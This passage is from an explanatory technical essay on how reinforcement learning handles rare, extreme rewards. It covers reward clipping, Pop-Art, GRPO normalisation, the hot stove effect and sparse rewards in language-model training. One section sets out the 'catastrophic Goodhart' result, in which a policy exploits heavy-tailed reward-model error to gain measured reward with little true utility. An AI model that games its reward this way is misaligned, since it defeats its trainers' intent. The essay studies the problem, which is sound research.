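PPO normally uses three clipping tricks, which limit how far the likelihood ratio can move from 1, limit changes to the value estimates, and cap the size of the whole gradient. Garg and colleagues found that these tricks largely removed the heavy-tailedness added by reusing data, although they did not change the advantages. To test whether this was the tricks' main benefit, the researchers switched off all three and used a relative of the median of means instead. They divided each batch into blocks, computed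 a gradient for each block, and took the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the block gradients. This performed nearly as well as standard PPO on seven of the eight tasks.

In a separate experiment, clipping large negative advantages at a threshold tuned for each task improved performance on five of the eight tasks. These advantages seem to have come partly from value estimates that were too high, so clipping them removed errors. At the railway crossing, a large negative advantage would be accurate, and clipping it would remove most of its information about the collision. With block gradients, the blocks without the collision would outweigh the one that contained it.

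### When the error in the reward is heavy-tailed

An extreme reward is sometimes a scoring error. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, the reward model, learns from human judgements to score answers. Because these scores contain errors, the training objective usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original, or base, model. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate this, divide each answer's probability under the new policy by its probability under the base model, take the logarithm, and average over the new policy's answers.

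Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail. The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the measured reward as true utility plus error. If the base model's measured reward is heavy-tailed, there is a policy with an average reward above any chosen number and a KL divergence below any chosen limit. (Heavy-tailed here means that the tail falls more slowly than any exponential, which includes some distributions with finite variance.)

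To construct the policy, choose a high score t and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward. If q(t) is the base model's probability of scoring above t, the KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log((c/t) / q(t))

For c = 10, a power-law tail with q(t) = t^-3 and an exponential tail with q(t) = e^(-t), where e is now the base of natural logarithms, give very different results:

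| Score t | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence, power-law tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the power-law tail, the policy can behave almost exactly like the base model and still gain ten points on average from a tiny chance of an enormous score, so the objective favours something very like a Pascalian offer. If true utility is light-tailed and the divergence goes to zero, the policy is no more useful than the base model, however high its measured reward.

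The theorem shows that such policies exist but not that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the training process. Learning from samples gives some protection, because with the power-law tail the base model scores above a million only once in 10^18 answers. To reach such a score, an agent would probably need to learn from intermediate scores along the way.

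They also prove a more favourable result: if the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty leads to arbitrarily high utility. They doubt that error and utility are independent in practice.

To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found nothing to exploit. Producing the best example 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and both models are small by current standards,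 so these results are weak evidence about later reward models.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. The order-2 divergences of the three power-law policies in the table are about 9, 14 and 18, so the penalty rises as the score becomes more extreme. They prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also bounds the gain in measured reward, provided the tail falls at least as fast as exp(-t^θ) for some positive θ, up to constants. This condition allows fairly heavy tails but not power laws. For order 2, though, a finite second moment is enough, by the same kind of argument that gave sqrt(up).

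In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the Rényi penalty kept the measured reward closer to a separate, more trusted reward than the KL penalty did. Common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so in one set of experiments they made the rewards heavy-tailed artificially. In another, they directly attacked weaknesses in the reward models.

They also show that best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, avoids the worst of the problem under the same tail condition. It makes any answer at most n times as likely as it was under the base model, so an answer the base model gives once in 10^18 attempts remains extremely unlikely.

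Bounding the reward would also prevent catastrophic Goodhart. But Kwa and colleagues warn that if a stock-trading agent's profits are heavy-tailed, clipping them removes the agent's incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

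## Clipping, rescaling and normalising rewards

Extreme rewards make averages unreliable, so statisticians limit them. Builders of deep reinforcement-learning agents do so because one huge reward can damage a neural network. Some of their remedies preserve the reward's full value, but others permanently shrink it, so the agent undervalues the reward no matter how often it occurs in training.

### Why large rewards destabilise a network

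A network learns to estimate values by comparing each estimate with a target and changing its parameters in proportion to the error. If the targets are usually around 1 and one of them is 10^9, the update for that target is about a billion times larger than normal. Because all states share the same parameters, that single update can ruin every estimate.

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) explains why large targets cause the most trouble in a network's lower layers. Updates to the last layer grow in proportion to the targets. Updates to the layers below depend on the error multiplied by the last layer's weights, and both of these grow with the targets, so doubling the targets quadruples the updates to those layers.

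A smaller step size protects the network but slows all other learning. To show this, van Hasselt and colleagues trained a small network to convert binary numbers into their values. Most of the numbers were below 1,024, but every thousandth was 65,535. With ordinary gradient descent, the best step size was so small that the network hardly improved between one large number and the next.

### Clipping in DQN

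DQN, the deep Q-network that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, learned to play 49 Atari video games using the same settings for each. Rewards vary greatly in size across these games, from 1 for a point in Pong to as much as 1,600 for a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, so DQN clipped every reward to the range from -1 to +1. De la Cruz, Du and Taylor (2018) report in *Pre-training with Non-Expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that A3C, a later policy-gradient agent, also clipped rewards to this range.

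Clipping changes nothing in Pong, but in most games it makes the agent maximise the number of rewards instead of their sum. Suppose one action has a 1% chance of giving a reward of 1,000 and another always gives 1. The first action is worth 10 on average, but clipping reduces this to 0.01, while the second is still worth 1. An agent with unlimited data would learn these clipped values perfectly and always choose the second action, even though the first is better.

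Clipping also shrinks the penalties for catastrophes. On the drive home, the penalty for a collision becomes no larger than the penalty for one minute of driving. The shortcut would then seem better than the highway, with a clipped return of about -36 against -45, even if every trip on it ended in a collision.

DQN also clipped the TD error, which alone can reverse the agent's choice. Suppose an agent receives the full reward of 1,000 but limits each error to between -1 and +1. Each win then raises the estimate V by one step size, while each of the roughly 99 misses per win lowers it by V times the step size. The increases and decreases balance when V is about 0.01.

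### Pop-Art

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed replacing clipping with Pop-Art, which keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets and trains the network on the normalised target (Y - μ)/σ. Whenever μ or σ changes, Pop-Art adjusts the last layer so that all the network's estimates stay the same in the original units.

If b is the step size of the running statistics, a normalised target can never be further from zero than

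sqrt((1 - b)/b)

With b = 10^-4, this limit is about 100, even for a target of 10^9. The jackpot keeps its value because it raises σ, and the algorithm multiplies the network's output by σ to restore the original units. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that Pop-Art is equivalent to updating the last layer at full size and dividing the lower layers' updates by σ².

However, if ordinary rewards are close to zero, one jackpot of 10^9 raises σ to about 10^7, and σ takes about 230,000 more targets to fall back to 100. Until then, the lower layers learn very little from ordinary rewards.

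Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the typical gradient size in each of 57 Atari games. For the middle 95% of games, these sizes ranged over more than six orders of magnitude without clipping, almost four with clipping, and less than two with Pop-Art. No single step size could have suited all the games without clipping or Pop-Art.

The scores changed greatly in both directions:

| Game | With clipping | With Pop-Art |
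|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Time Pilot | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 60,142 | 589 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent received the same reward for eating a ghost as for eating a pellet, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which brings many points and starts the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at everything that moved, which was safer and earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents plan only a dozen or so seconds ahead. Over all 57 games, Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32, and the median difference was close to zero. Learning from the true sizes of rewards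 therefore does not necessarily raise an agent's score, at least when the agent plans only a short way ahead.

### Squashing functions

A squashing function compresses large numbers but keeps their order. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, apply one to value estimates instead of clipping rewards. They point out that a clipped agent cannot distinguish between knocking down one pin and all ten in the game Bowling. Their function is

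h(z) = sign(z)(sqrt(|z| + 1) - 1) + cz

where c is a small constant. The network learns squashed values Q. To compute a target, the agent undoes the squashing of the next state's best value, discounts it, adds the reward and squashes the result:

h(r + g·h^-1(Q(s', a')))

If nothing in the task is random, the network learns h of the true value for every action. Since h is an increasing function, the best action still has the highest learned value.

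When outcomes are random, the agent averages them after h has squashed them, which is not the same as applying h to their average. For example, an agent might choose between a 10^-4 chance of a reward of 10^6 and a certain reward of 50. With c = 0.001, h(10^6) is about 1,999 and h(50) is about 6.19. The table shows what an agent would learn from unlimited data under different treatments of the reward. Symlog, in the last row, is the function sign(x)·ln(|x| + 1).

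| Treatment | 10^-4 chance of 10^6 | Sure 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 |
| Clipping to ±1 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| h with c = 0.001 | 0.20 | 6.19 |
| h with c = 0.01 | 1.10 | 6.64 |
| Symlog | 0.0014 | 3.93 |

Only the agent that learns from raw rewards takes the gamble. Squashing shrinks large losses as well as large gains. If each drive home counts as a single draw and c is 0.001, the shortcut scores about -5.07 and the highway -5.83, so the agent takes the shortcut across the railway.

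Pohlen and colleagues, who used c = 0.01, acknowledge that their guarantee about the best action covers only deterministic tasks. For random tasks, they prove that the values converge if the discount factor is below a limit, which is about 0.02 for their function, but they used 0.999. A version with a larger network still beat the average human on 40 of 42 Atari games. When they removed the squashing in a test on six games, learning remained stable but scores were much lower.

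An agent that squashes its returns can still accept Pascalian offers. For very large payoffs, the square root in h hardly matters, and h(z) is close to cz. With c = 0.001, a gamble on such a payoff beats a sure 50 once its true expected value exceeds about 6,200. Symlog grows far more slowly, so at a probability of 10^-4 the prize would need about 17,000 digits to beat a sure 50. Even the logarithm of Yudkowsky's 3^^^^3 is much larger than such a number, so an agent using symlog would also take a gamble on that prize at this probability.

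Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, found a way to compress large numbers without distorting averages. Their agent, DreamerV3, learns a model of its environment and practises on imagined experience. It was the first to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data or a designed curriculum. It uses symlog for its observations, but for rewards and returns, which may be random, it does the following:

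1. It lays out a fixed row of values between about -4.85 × 10^8 and +4.85 × 10^8, with the gaps growing exponentially away from zero.
2. The network outputs a probability for each value.
3. Training moves these probabilities towards the values nearest to the observed outcome.
4. The estimate is the average of the values, weighted by their probabilities.

The size of an update depends only on the probabilities, so a large reward does not cause a large gradient. Yet the estimate for the gamble in the table is 100 once the probabilities are right, and the agent takes it. The difficulty is precision. An error of one in a million in the probability of the highest value shifts the estimate by 485. (Like other methods with a fixed range of values, DreamerV3 counts anything beyond the end of the row as the last value.)

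When DreamerV3 updates its policy, it also divides returns by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, unless that gap is less than 1. Hafner and colleagues chose percentiles so that a few outliers would not shrink all the other returns. A jackpot in fewer than 5% of returns therefore has little effect on the divisor and keeps its size relative to ordinary returns. If ordinary returns span 100 points, a jackpot of 10^6 is still about 10,000 times as large as that span after rescaling.

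### Group normalisation in GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a policy-gradient method for language models that first appeared in the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024. DeepSeek later used it at larger scale to train its reasoning model R1, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts. For each prompt, the model writes a group of G answers, and each answer receives a reward. The advantage of answer i, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is

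A_i = (r_i - mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose one answer earns R, which is greater than zero, and the other G - 1 earn nothing. The mean is R/G. The winner is R(G - 1)/G above it and every other answer is R/G below it, so the variance is

(1/G)·[(R(G - 1)/G)² + (G - 1)(R/G)²] = R²(G - 1)/G²

The standard deviation is therefore R·sqrt(G - 1)/G. Dividing the winner's deviation by this gives

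A = (G - 1)/sqrt(G - 1) = sqrt(G - 1)

The size of the reward, R, cancels out. With 16 answers, the winner's advantage is about 3.9 whether the reward is 1 or 10^9, and each of the others has an advantage of about -0.26. (Some programs compute the variance by dividing by G - 1 instead of the group size, G. For that version, *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gives a bound on the advantage, which is 3.75 for 16 samples.) The size of a catastrophe cancels out too. *ViRA* (2026) proves that if all G answers in a group are correct and one incurs an extra penalty of any size, that answer's advantage is -sqrt(G - 1).

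Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that no reward in a group of G answers can have an advantage above sqrt(G - 1). They also show that an extreme reward almost removes the differences between the other answers' advantages. If one of 16 answers receives a reward of 10^9 and the rest receive between 0 and 100, the best and worst of the rest have almost identical advantages.

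Now suppose that eight of the 16 answers choose the jackpot gamble, which pays 10^9 with probability 10^-6, and the other eight take a sure 100. In almost every group, all eight gambles pay nothing, so each has an advantage of -1, for a total of -8. About eight groups in a million contain a jackpot, and in those groups the gambles' advantages add up to only +2.1. Training therefore steers the model away from the gamble, although its expected value is ten times that of the sure 100.

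Without the division by the standard deviation, the totals would be -400 in an ordinary group and about +500 million in a group with a jackpot. Averaged over all groups, the jackpots would contribute +4,000 and outweigh the -400, so the average update would make the gamble more likely. Training would still have to sample a jackpot for this to happen, and the resulting update would be enormous.

The same bias appears with much less extreme odds. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of yes-or-no outcomes. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. This rule penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the average reward is highest when the model reports its actual probability estimate.

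Suppose an event has a true probability of 90% and the group consists of two answers, 90% and 99%. The 99% answer earns 0.095 more than the other if the event happens and 2.3 less if it doesn't, so the 90% answer is better on average. But in a group of two, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. The overconfident answer scores higher nine times out of ten, so training reinforces it.

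The bias also appeared with larger groups. In a simulation by Bereket and Leskovec with 20 categories of question, GRPO pushed predictions to the lowest available probability, 1%, when the true probability was below 50%, and to the highest, 99%, when it was above 50%. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the results of gene-editing experiments, with four answers per group. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.29 with GRPO and no more than 0.04 with PPO. Removing the standard deviation from GRPO also reduced the gap to 0.04. This is direct evidence that normalisation can make a model underweight large, infrequent losses that it has seen many times.

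### Discounting and the cap on values

Bounded rewards and discounting together limit every value. If no reward exceeds Rmax and the discount factor g is below 1, the highest possible return is

Rmax(1 + g + g² + ...) = Rmax/(1 - g)

If rewards are at most 1, the return is capped at 100 with a discount factor g of 0.99, at 333 with DreamerV3's 0.997, and at 1,000 with Pohlen and colleagues' 0.999. A task that ends after a single reward needs no discounting, and its cap is the maximum reward, Rmax.

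De Blanc's proof requires unbounded utility, so it does not apply to an agent with such a cap. With clipped rewards and g = 0.99, a sure reward of 1 is worth more than any gamble with less than a 1% chance of success, even if winning means the maximum reward at every step forever. Once Bostrom's mugger has promised a reward at the cap, promising more does not improve the offer, and it makes the offer worse if the agent finds the larger promise less believable.

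Discounting also shrinks distant losses. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss 1,000 steps away counts for about 1/23,000 of its size, so even a certain catastrophe may have little influence if it is far enough away. With a factor of 0.999, the same loss counts for 37% of its size.

A cap on rewards does not by itself stop an agent from learning to avoid rare dangers, because the designer can rescale the rewards to fit within the cap. If all the rewards on the drive home are divided by two million, a collision gives a reward of -1 and each minute gives -0.0000005. Every reward now lies between -1 and +1, and the highway is still the better road. But the ten minutes that the shortcut usually saves are now worth only 0.000005, which is too small a signal for a network to learn from easily. Clipping the original rewards instead keeps the time saving large enough to learn from, but understates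 how bad a collision is.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

All these methods are still in use, though clipping every reward to ±1 is no longer the only way to train a game-playing agent. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on DreamerV3 and keeps a form of return normalisation. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains language-model agents, clips the small rewards it gives for intermediate progress. This clipping affected 0.4% to 5.2% of turns.

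Language models often learn from rewards that are bounded from the start. In training on mathematics, a correct final answer typically earns 1 and a wrong one 0. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO with such rewards as its main baseline. No reward can be enormous under this scheme, although a correct answer can be rare. *SPPO* (2026) derives that if a fraction p of a group of G answers succeeds, each success has an advantage of about sqrt((1 - p)/p). Rarer successes therefore receive more reinforcement, up to a limit of sqrt(G - 1) when only one answer succeeds.

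Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the group's standard deviation, mainly because doing so magnifies trivial differences. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 can produce much the same advantages as 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Its method omits the division, which led to faster improvement in a direct comparison. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains models to recommend items, a hit on an item named by one of 40 people could earn the same advantage as a hit on one named by all 40.

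The type of reward seems to matter. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division helped when rewards were finely graded and noisy, but made little difference when they were a reliable 0 or 1.

Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which contains many groups. *TRiMS* (2026) does this to stop groups with a single success from dominating the update. This also preserves the relative sizes of rewards across the batch, so an enormous reward counts for more than a trivial difference in another group. But the reward's absolute size still cancels out. In a batch of 512 groups of 16, a single enormous reward would have an advantage of about 85 whether it was 10^6 or 10^9, and it would reduce the advantages in every other group to almost nothing.

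Li and colleagues instead limit extreme rewards more tightly. Before normalising, their method passes each reward's distance from a robust average through a function that levels off, much like smooth clipping. This preserves the differences between ordinary answers when one reward is corrupted. But it would also limit a genuine extreme reward, so the model would learn little about how much that outcome matters.

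## What the agent stops trying and what it never reaches

An agent can only clip, squash or normalise the rewards it receives, and its behaviour partly determines which rewards it receives. If it stops trying an action, it learns nothing more about where that action leads. If a reward comes only after a long series of correct actions, the agent may never reach it. In either case, the agent's data can lack an outcome that another agent in the same environment would see often.

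### The hot stove effect

Learners repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly. If they overrate an option, they keep choosing it and new results correct the mistake, but if they underrate one, they stop choosing it and the mistake remains. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this bias the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold lids too. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, gives the example of restaurants. People go back to the ones they liked, so an unlucky first meal can put them off a good one for years.

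Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that a learner can underestimate an option without giving up on it completely. Suppose a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their average is positive, it draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. It then averages all the payoffs. This final average is negative 58.7% of the time and has an expected value of -0.141, even though the true mean is 0.

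The bias arises because the first payoffs keep more weight in the final average after a bad start than after a good one. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more draws bring the expected final average down to 1/6, but if they average -1, the single extra draw brings it up only to -2/3. More variable payoffs make the bias larger, and with a standard deviation of 5 it is -0.705. Denrell proves that some negative bias occurs for any payoff distribution, as long as a higher early average always leads to a larger second sample. The same holds for learners that give more weight to recent payoffs, as TD learning with a fixed step size does.

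Better statistical methods only partly reduce the bias. Denrell also considers learners that start with an accurate prior and update it by Bayes' rule. Their estimates are right on average, but when the payoffs and the prior are both normally distributed, more than half of the learners end up with estimates below the prior mean, offset by a minority with higher estimates. Denrell and March point out that slower or less precise learning also reduces the bias, but such a learner stays longer with options that really are poor.

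### Why epsilon-greedy learning prefers a sure payoff

Epsilon-greedy is one of the simplest learning algorithms. In each round the agent picks an option at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise picks the one with the highest average reward so far. Suppose one lever always pays 0 and another pays +1 or -1 with equal probability. An agent that maximises expected return should be indifferent between them. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, prove that the probability of an epsilon-greedy agent choosing the safe lever approaches 1. Their theorem assumes that:

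- ε shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that the expected number of random choices grows without limit.
- One of the options with the highest mean pays a fixed amount.
- All other options have continuous payoff distributions that are symmetric around their means. (The proof also works for the lever that pays +1 or -1.)
- No distribution has heavier tails than a bell curve.

The proof tracks the running total of the gamble's payoffs. While the total is positive, the agent plays the gamble in almost every round, so the total changes quickly and soon falls back to zero. Once the total is negative, the agent plays the gamble only when it explores, so the total changes very slowly and can stay negative for a long time. As ε shrinks, these negative periods take up nearly all the rounds.

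If ε stays fixed, the aversion to risk is only partial. The total then behaves like a random walk that moves at different speeds on the two sides of zero. In the long run, the chance that the agent's average favours the gamble in a given round is

sqrt(ε/2) / (sqrt(ε/2) + sqrt(1 - ε/2))

This is about 19% when ε is 10%, and about 7% when ε is 1%.

Haupt and Narayanan's simulations suggest that the effect does not depend strictly on their assumptions. It also appeared with asymmetric payoffs, and in a weaker form when no option paid a fixed amount. In another simulation the gamble paid between -1 and 1.2, so it was better on average than the sure 0. In theory the agent must eventually prefer the gamble, but the bias against it lasted a long time.

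One of their two corrections divides each payoff by the square root of the probability with which the agent chose that option. When the agent prefers another option, it rarely plays the gamble but gives each payoff more weight, so the total varies equally fast on both sides of zero. They prove that this removes the bias for two options with a mean of zero, one of them a sure payoff, provided ε shrinks more slowly than 1/sqrt(t), where t is the number of rounds. The correction failed in a simulation with three options. Dividing by the probability itself, the usual way to make such an estimate unbiased, overcorrected and made the agent seek risk.

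The other correction is optimism. The agent adds a bonus to each option's average:

ρ·sqrt(log t / N)

N is the number of times the agent has chosen the option, and ρ is a constant. The bonus for a neglected option grows until the agent tries it again. If ρ is large enough, the bonus removes the bias for any number of options with equal means.

### Giving up on jackpots and on dangers

The one-in-a-million jackpot gamble is far from symmetric, and an epsilon-greedy agent comes to prefer the sure reward almost at once. After one miss, the gamble's average is 0, against 100 for the sure reward. If ε stays at 10%, the agent plays the gamble in 5% of rounds, so its first jackpot takes about 20 million rounds on average. From that point on, an agent that averages all its rewards will almost certainly prefer the gamble.

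Reducing exploration over time makes the wait far longer. Haupt and Narayanan's simulations set ε to 1/t, which satisfies the conditions of their theorem. An agent that prefers the sure reward then plays the gamble about 11 times in a billion rounds. A million plays would take about e^2,000,000 rounds, a number with almost 870,000 digits. The gamble has the higher mean, so the agent is still certain to prefer it eventually, but this guarantee has no practical value.

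Rare, large losses produce the opposite error. In *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), Denrell shows that this kind of learning can lead to risk-seeking when a gamble is negatively skewed, meaning that it usually pays a little more than its average and occasionally much less. Most short samples of such a gamble contain no large loss, so it looks better than it is, and the learner keeps choosing it.

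The shortcut home, for example, takes 35 minutes instead of the highway's 45, but one trip in 100,000 ends in a collision, which adds a penalty of two million. An epsilon-greedy car takes the shortcut on almost every trip until its first collision. If that collision comes on the nth shortcut trip, the shortcut's average reward falls to -(35 + 2,000,000/n), which is worse than the highway's -45 only if n is below 200,000. The first collision comes that early for 86% of cars, and they switch to the highway. The other 14% have made so many safe trips by then that a single collision doesn't change their choice.

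Once a car has switched, the hot stove effect helps keep it off a road that really is worse, but it can also keep a car off a better one. If a collision happened only once in a million trips, the shortcut would be worth -37 and would be the right choice. About 18% of cars would still crash within their first 200,000 shortcut trips and give it up. A car that crashed on its 10,000th shortcut trip would need 190,000 more safe ones to prefer the shortcut again. If it took the shortcut on only 5% of its trips home, that would take 3.8 million trips home.

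*Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* also predicts that learners take more risks when they can see what the option they rejected would have returned. This information removes the cause of the hot stove effect, because learners no longer have to choose an option to get data about it. A car that received reports of every collision at the crossing could keep updating its estimate for the shortcut while taking the highway.

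People are similarly attracted to negatively skewed gambles. Olschewski, Spektor and Le Mens report seven studies in which people seemed to prefer such gambles because the gambles paid more than the alternative in most direct comparisons. The researchers could make people prefer either option by changing which one won more often, even when the two had identical payoff distributions.

### Rewards behind a long series of choices

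Some rewards are rare only because the agent doesn't know how to get them. Suppose a reward requires L correct choices in a row, with A actions available each time and a single mistake ending the run. An agent that chooses at random makes each choice correctly with probability 1/A, so it reaches the reward with probability

(1/A)^L = A^-L

An agent that chooses at random among four actions has a 4^-10 chance of getting ten choices in a row right. That is about one in a million, the same as the chance of the jackpot. With twenty choices, it falls to about one in a trillion. But an agent that knew the sequence would collect this reward in every run, while no policy can improve the odds of the jackpot gamble.

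If every correct choice earned a small reward, the agent could try the four actions at each stage in turn and repeat the correct one on later runs. It would then need at most about 40 runs instead of a million.

The standard historical example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. To score its first points, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump across to other parts of the room, avoid a rolling skull and reach a key. DQN scored zero on it in 2015. Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues introduced in 2019, averaged more than 43,000 points, roughly nine times the average human score that researchers use as a reference for this game. It works as follows:

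1. The agent keeps an archive of the different situations it has reached.
2. It picks one from the archive and returns to it, in the original version by restoring a saved state of the game.
3. It explores from there and adds any new situations to the archive.
4. Once it has found a high-scoring sequence, it trains a policy to reproduce the sequence reliably.

Returning to a saved state has the same benefit as starting runs at the second or third of the three doors: the agent doesn't have to repeat every earlier success by luck. It requires an environment that can be reset, such as a game or a simulator. (A later version of Go-Explore could instead use a trained policy to get back.)

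### When every sampled answer fails

Language models have the same difficulty when only a correct final answer earns a reward. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. If every answer in the group earns 0, every advantage is 0. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient for that problem is then exactly zero, apart from the KL penalty, so the model does not learn to avoid repeating its failures.

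If the model solves a problem with probability p, all G answers fail with probability (1 - p)^G. For p = 0.001 and G = 16, this is 0.999^16, or about 98.4%. A model that meets the problem 20 times in training, with 16 answers each time, has only a 27% chance of sampling any correct answer. When exactly one of the 16 answers is correct, normalisation gives it an advantage of about 3.9, so a single success can have a strong effect.

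Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate how high the success rate must be for at least half of all groups to carry a signal. With eight answers per group it is 8.3%, and the same calculation gives about 4.2% for 16. They also show that a model can fall below this level during training. They trained a small coding model on worked solutions, for between one and about six passes through the data, and then applied GRPO. The extra passes raised the model's success rate before GRPO from 15% to 19%, but lowered its best chance of solving a problem within ten tries after GRPO from 81% to 48%.

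The heavily trained versions gave much less varied answers. In one run, the success rate of the most heavily trained version fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2% at step 200. At 2%, about 85% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one. A larger model that started with success rates of 35% or more stayed well above the threshold and did not collapse. These two cases fit the explanation, although the models also differed in other ways.

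Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several proposed remedies on a task that their model never solved at the start. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, received a written list of connections in a star-shaped graph and had to give the path from the centre to a named end point. The hard version had ten branches of ten nodes each. Four methods failed completely:

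- Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation.
- VinePPO, which scores each step of an answer by how much it raises the success rate of attempts to finish from there.
- Rewarding Progress, which does the same but has another model, the prover, make those attempts.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, which rewards the model for getting at least one of N answers right and so encourages variety.

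VinePPO's step-by-step rewards were all zero because no attempt succeeded from any intermediate step. For Rewarding Progress, Prakash and Buvanesh tried two provers, which could solve 65% and 85% of the hard problems. The provers gave non-zero scores to about 50% and 60% of the steps, respectively, but the model's answers often degenerated into repeated characters, perhaps because the provers worked too differently from the model. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning gives failures a large negative weight when success is unlikely, which also led to repetition. All four methods worked on graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%.

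Adding easier problems worked without any change to the algorithm. When half the training problems were graphs with five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the hard ones too. Adding problems easier than these did not help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to check only two branches before answering, and with five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without searching. In both cases it solved only the easy half of the data. Mixing all four types in equal parts worked, so the designer didn't need to know in advance which type would help. The experiment covers one small model and one artificial task, but it shows that finer rewards don't help if they all depend on a success the model never reaches.

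### Can training reach what the model never sampled?

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used partial credit to get a model past this barrier. They wrote a family of programming puzzles in a new language so that the model could not have seen the solutions before. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 tries at each, and ordinary GRPO made no progress. They then rewarded the model for the fraction of test cases its programs passed. With this reward alone, the model's progress levelled off after about 100 steps, and it produced almost no complete solutions.

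But when they continued training from that point and rewarded only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. The partial credit had apparently made complete solutions just common enough to sample. None of the models they tested could solve puzzles in the hardest families.

When a model got all eight answers to a mathematics problem wrong, Tang and colleagues sampled eight more, with a prompt that listed the wrong answers to avoid. They then replaced some of the failures in the update with correct answers from the second set. With a 4-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO stopped solving additional training problems after about 150 steps, and sampling more answers without the list did not help. With their method, the number of unsolved problems kept falling. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the average score on six benchmarks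 was 49% with their method, 44% with GRPO and 42% with GRPO plus extra samples.

Ordinary training can also make some unsolved problems solvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 tries. A substantial fraction of them became solvable early in training, probably because skills learned on other problems carried over. But 256 failures do not prove that the model could not solve a problem, since a model that succeeds on 0.1% of tries will still fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

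Chen and colleagues also found that the problems the model stopped solving outnumbered those it started solving. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, its success rate on a single try barely rose, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its chance of solving a problem within 256 tries fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training kept reinforcing solutions that already worked, and the model produced others less and less often. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the neglected solutions may never have failed.

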